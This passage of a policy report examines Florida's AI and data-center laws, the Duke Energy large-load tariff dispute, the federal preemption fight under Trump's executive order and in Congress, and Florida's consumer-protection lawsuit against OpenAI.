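Duke argued that these terms protected other customers well enough without a separate rate. Walt Trierweiler, the state's public counsel, whose office represents customers of investor-owned utilities, told an August hearing that the plan "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). The advocacy group Food & Water Watch objected that households and small businesses already subsidize the customer class that data centers would join (*FL PSC Punts on Ratepayer Protection by Considering Duke's Data Center Loophole*).

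Food & Water Watch also says the law requires a new rate class. The text does not expressly require one, but the group's underlying objection is strong. The advance payment covers the cost of extending service, but Duke would apparently have to recover much of the cost of any new power plant through its rates and minimum bills, and it did not design its existing business rates for customers of this size.

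Duke said its shareholders would bear the loss from a default, according to WFSU's *Florida regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents* (2026). SB 484 in effect requires this, but the commission would have to enforce it by refusing to let Duke add the loss to customers' rates later.

Trierweiler's office and the advocacy group Florida Rising had asked the commission to reject the plan without a full hearing. The commission refused on July 28, finding that the case raised factual questions that needed evidence. By October 20 it had received more than 4,400 consumer comments, though most objected to rate increases in general and called for renewable energy.

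The staff's October 22 memo gave the commissioners three options: approve the tariff, reject it, or reject it and let Duke file a modified version. The staff also recommended changes, including to the collateral requirement. The commissioners were due to vote on November 3. Arradondo (2026) reported on October 2, in *TECO files state plan to protect power customers from data centers*, that Tampa Electric and other utilities have also filed plans, so the commissioners' reading of the law matters beyond Duke.

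### Local disputes

Florida has more than 100 data centers, but none of the hyperscale AI sites that prompted the law had opened by August 2026, according to WLRN's *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (2026). SB 484's effect on household bills is therefore untested. Much of the conflict so far has been over whether to allow the sites at all. Some counties have adopted moratoriums, and David Jolly, the leading Democrat in the governor's race, also campaigned for a moratorium.

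Some residents near the site of Project Tango, a large data center proposed for western Palm Beach County, oppose it partly because it would be close to their homes. SB 484 lets the county decide whether to allow such a project. Duke's tariff could cover sites including one planned for Fort Meade in central Florida. Even if the commission makes the developer there pay all of its electricity costs, residents who object to the noise or location would have to raise those objections with local officials.

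## Can Washington override Florida's AI laws, and should it?

DeSantis was right that an executive order cannot preempt a state law. Federal regulations can, but only if agencies issue them under powers Congress has given them.

He was also right that Congress can override state AI laws, because AI services cross state lines and the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. But in a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass a law. Congress has to regulate private parties instead, which it can do by giving companies a right to operate free of state rules, as it did for airlines in 1978. DeSantis had suggested that the ten-year moratorium might be unconstitutional. Careless wording might have made it so, but Congress could probably have fixed the wording.

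### What the order does instead

In his order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A court will not strike down a state law for conflicting with a president's policy, so the task force needs a legal argument that does not depend on the order.

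Trump suggested two grounds for challenging a state AI law. The first is that existing federal regulations already preempt it, which is hard to show because few federal regulations deal with AI. The second is that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts have long held that states may not favor their own businesses over those of other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge of this kind to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies in other states do business.

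After that ruling, the commerce argument looks weak against Florida. The AI Bill of Rights would have treated Florida companies and outside companies alike, and SB 484 regulates utilities and building sites inside the state. The free-speech problem with age checks is a bigger threat to the chatbot rules, and technology companies could have raised it in court even if Trump had signed nothing.

Trump also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs or forces companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Being listed has no legal effect by itself, but other parts of the order depend on the list. The deadline was March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Commerce had still not published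 the list in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's newsletter *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Neither half of DeSantis's package was law by the deadline, so a list of existing laws published on time could not have included them. The AI Bill of Rights died on March 13, the same day SB 484 won final passage.

States with listed laws would lose access to "non-deployment funds" from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet networks. These funds are for purposes other than building the networks. Trump also told agencies to consider limiting other grants to states that either don't pass a conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce one while they receive the money.

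Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add only conditions Congress has allowed. The Supreme Court also requires that conditions be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Trump's lawyers seem to have anticipated this, because the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules endanger broadband projects. That connection is weak for a law about parental consent. Still, even a state that wins in court could first go years without the money, which may be enough to worry a legislature.

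The remaining steps fall to two regulators. Once Commerce publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission has 90 days to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Congress gave the commission power over communications by wire and radio, but it is doubtful that this covers what AI developers must disclose. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had to issue a policy statement on when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers. Courts can reject an agency's reading of the law. Florida's proposals also did not require untruthful answers, since a reminder that a chatbot is not human, for example, is true.

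### Which Florida rules the order would spare

Trump's last instruction to his aides was to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Most of DeSantis's package falls under these exceptions.

| Florida provision | Status | Does an exception cover it? |
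|---|---|---|
| Parental consent and controls for companion chatbots | Died | Yes, child safety |
| Limits on AI teaching tools in schools | Died | Probably, as child safety or government use |
| Ban on public contracts with vendors tied to seven countries | Died | Yes, state procurement |
| Notices to adults that a bot is not human | Died | No |
| Limits on selling personal data | Died | No |
| Consent for AI-generated likenesses | Died | No |
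| Full-cost electricity tariffs for large users | Law | Yes, data center infrastructure |
| Water permits and local zoning powers | Law | Mostly; a general federal permitting reform could still override them |

The part of the package that became law thus falls almost entirely within the area Trump told his aides to leave alone. The tariff rules may not count as AI law, since they apply equally to a steel mill.

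But the exceptions bind only the aides drafting the bill. Congress can ignore them, and they do not restrict the task force or the Commerce Department.

### The Justice Department in court

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado. The state's law against "algorithmic discrimination" required companies to prevent their AI from unintentionally disadvantaging people by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

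The intervention in the Colorado case appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's was the only state AI law Trump named in the order. The department did not respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work the order started.

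The intervention had some effect. Jenner & Block reported that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction. By July, Colorado had repealed the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration still used it as an example that month in a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological.

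In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views.

In both cases the department backed a company that had already sued, and neither case involved Florida. The Colorado argument would be little use against DeSantis's package, which did not require companies to prevent unequal effects on different groups. The Minnesota case is more relevant to Florida, because DeSantis had also asked for protections against deepfakes and explicit material.

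In November, the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The case for one rulebook

Trump argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups," which have few lawyers. He wrote that some states force ideological bias into AI models and that some regulate beyond their borders. He also said that the United States is in a race with adversaries, most importantly China, and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. The White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, a figure that HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* repeats.

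The strongest objection to DeSantis's position is that one state's AI laws can affect people in other states. A company that sells one chatbot nationwide may find it cheapest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California's rules could then govern a product in Florida, although Floridians didn't elect the people who wrote them. Leaving every state free to regulate therefore does not guarantee the self-government DeSantis wants for Floridians.

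This argument is in tension with the one about compliance costs, however. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they do not have to build 50 versions of a product. They need separate versions only where state rules conflict or where following the strictest one everywhere would cost too much.

The number of bills also exaggerates the problem, because most bills fail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills on the most advanced AI models through June 2026. The strictest failed, while more modest ones that resembled what the industry already did became law. That is reassuring about advanced models, but it doesn't show how much state laws on privacy or chatbots differ. Complying with different laws surely costs money, but Trump gave no figure, and any estimate of the amount is still a guess.

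Whether Washington should override state AI laws also depends on what those laws regulate. Other states' rules hardly affect a data center in Florida, but they affect a chatbot sold nationwide. If Florida requires parental consent up to age 17 and another state requires it only up to 15, the chatbot's maker must either check where its teenage users live or apply Florida's rule to all of them, which would be a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI.

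Most of what DeSantis proposed has little to do with the race with China. Requiring a parent's permission before a 14-year-old opens a companion chatbot account does not noticeably slow the development of advanced AI. Expensive electricity might slow it, but Trump himself was willing to leave data center infrastructure largely to the states.

### DeSantis's case, and where the two part

Events so far support DeSantis's charge that Congress was offering an "AI amnesty." Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, companies would have spent more than a year with neither state AI rules nor a comprehensive federal law.

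DeSantis's argument for self-government is harder to assess. Members of Congress answer to voters too, and state legislatures can stall as badly as Congress. The Florida House, for example, refused to vote on his own bill. But Florida's failure to act does not prevent California from acting.

Trump and DeSantis both said they wanted to protect children, and both accepted that Congress could set a national rule. They disagreed about what should happen until then. Trump wrote that until a national standard existed, his administration had to "check the most onerous and excessive laws." DeSantis wanted states to regulate in the meantime and keep some of that power afterward.

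DeSantis has the better argument on the matters Florida took up. Power bills and land use are local, and Trump's own exceptions to preemption cover most of the child-safety rules. The case for a single national standard is stronger for rules on how companies develop and test their most powerful models, which Florida's package did not include, because an accident with one of those models would also affect people in other states.

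### Congress comes back to preemption

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the next serious attempt at preemption. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired preemption with federal duties for the largest developers of advanced AI.

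Safety groups thought the draft preempted too much for the protection it offered. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but concluded that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

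Yet the draft would have left much of DeSantis's agenda intact. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft would not affect state laws on companion bots or general laws that do not single out AI. The draft threatened state rules on AI developers, a kind of rule Florida had not proposed.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. Its sponsors still wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, made a more limited version of DeSantis's complaint about amnesty. He objected that the bill would preempt state laws at once, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish.

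By December preemption had largely dropped out of the leading proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, so states could go beyond the federal rules. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

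The White House had also changed its position. Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before then, officials had mostly dismissed such risks and focused on preempting state safety laws. In December the administration was setting deadlines for AI companies to hire outside safety auditors.

None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. A later compromise could still bring preemption back.

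### How far the Republican split went

Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also wanted states to remain free to protect children from AI. But Franklin's support for the July bill showed that not all Florida Republicans agreed with DeSantis.

The more surprising dissenter was Byron Donalds, the congressman running to succeed DeSantis. Trump had endorsed him, and a political group funded by the AI industry supported him. On June 1 Donalds said that he and Trump had "a slight disagreement" on AI and that states "do need to lead" in setting rules because getting good policy through Congress was so difficult (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026). Unlike DeSantis, who had a history of rivalry with Trump, Donalds had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel. He may have judged that Florida voters wanted AI regulation more than they wanted him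 to agree with the president.

Donalds opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers but supported city and state rules to protect water and electricity bills, according to Newborn (2026) in *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers*.

Byron Donalds won the governor's race on November 3. When the Associated Press called it, he had 50.1 percent of the vote and his Democratic opponent, David Jolly, had 48.7, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). Afterward Donalds repeated a campaign promise on X: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." The post did not mention preemption. Residents of Auburndale, in central Florida, are already fighting a proposed data center, and *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026) describes the dispute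 as an early test of the promise.

### Suing OpenAI without an AI law

On the day Donalds made his remarks about Trump, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said Florida was the first state to sue the company. Uthmeier brought ten counts under consumer-protection law and is seeking to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). He had earlier widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

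Uthmeier did not need the AI Bill of Rights to sue OpenAI. A state can sue any business, including an AI company, for deceiving customers. He alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and that the product gave children dangerous responses about self-harm, violence and planning crimes. But he has to prove deception or unfairness in court after the harm has happened. Under the AI Bill of Rights, he could have enforced specific duties, such as alerting a parent, against any platform that met its definition of a companion chatbot.

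In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopted additional safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

That request goes much further than anything in DeSantis's package. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a Florida judge's order to stop building models would affect its users everywhere. Such an order would be a far better example of one state regulating the whole country than a parental consent rule for Floridians is.

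Eight other states have since used the same kind of law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that their attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14 accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If Congress preempted only laws written specifically for AI, Florida and these eight states could go on suing.
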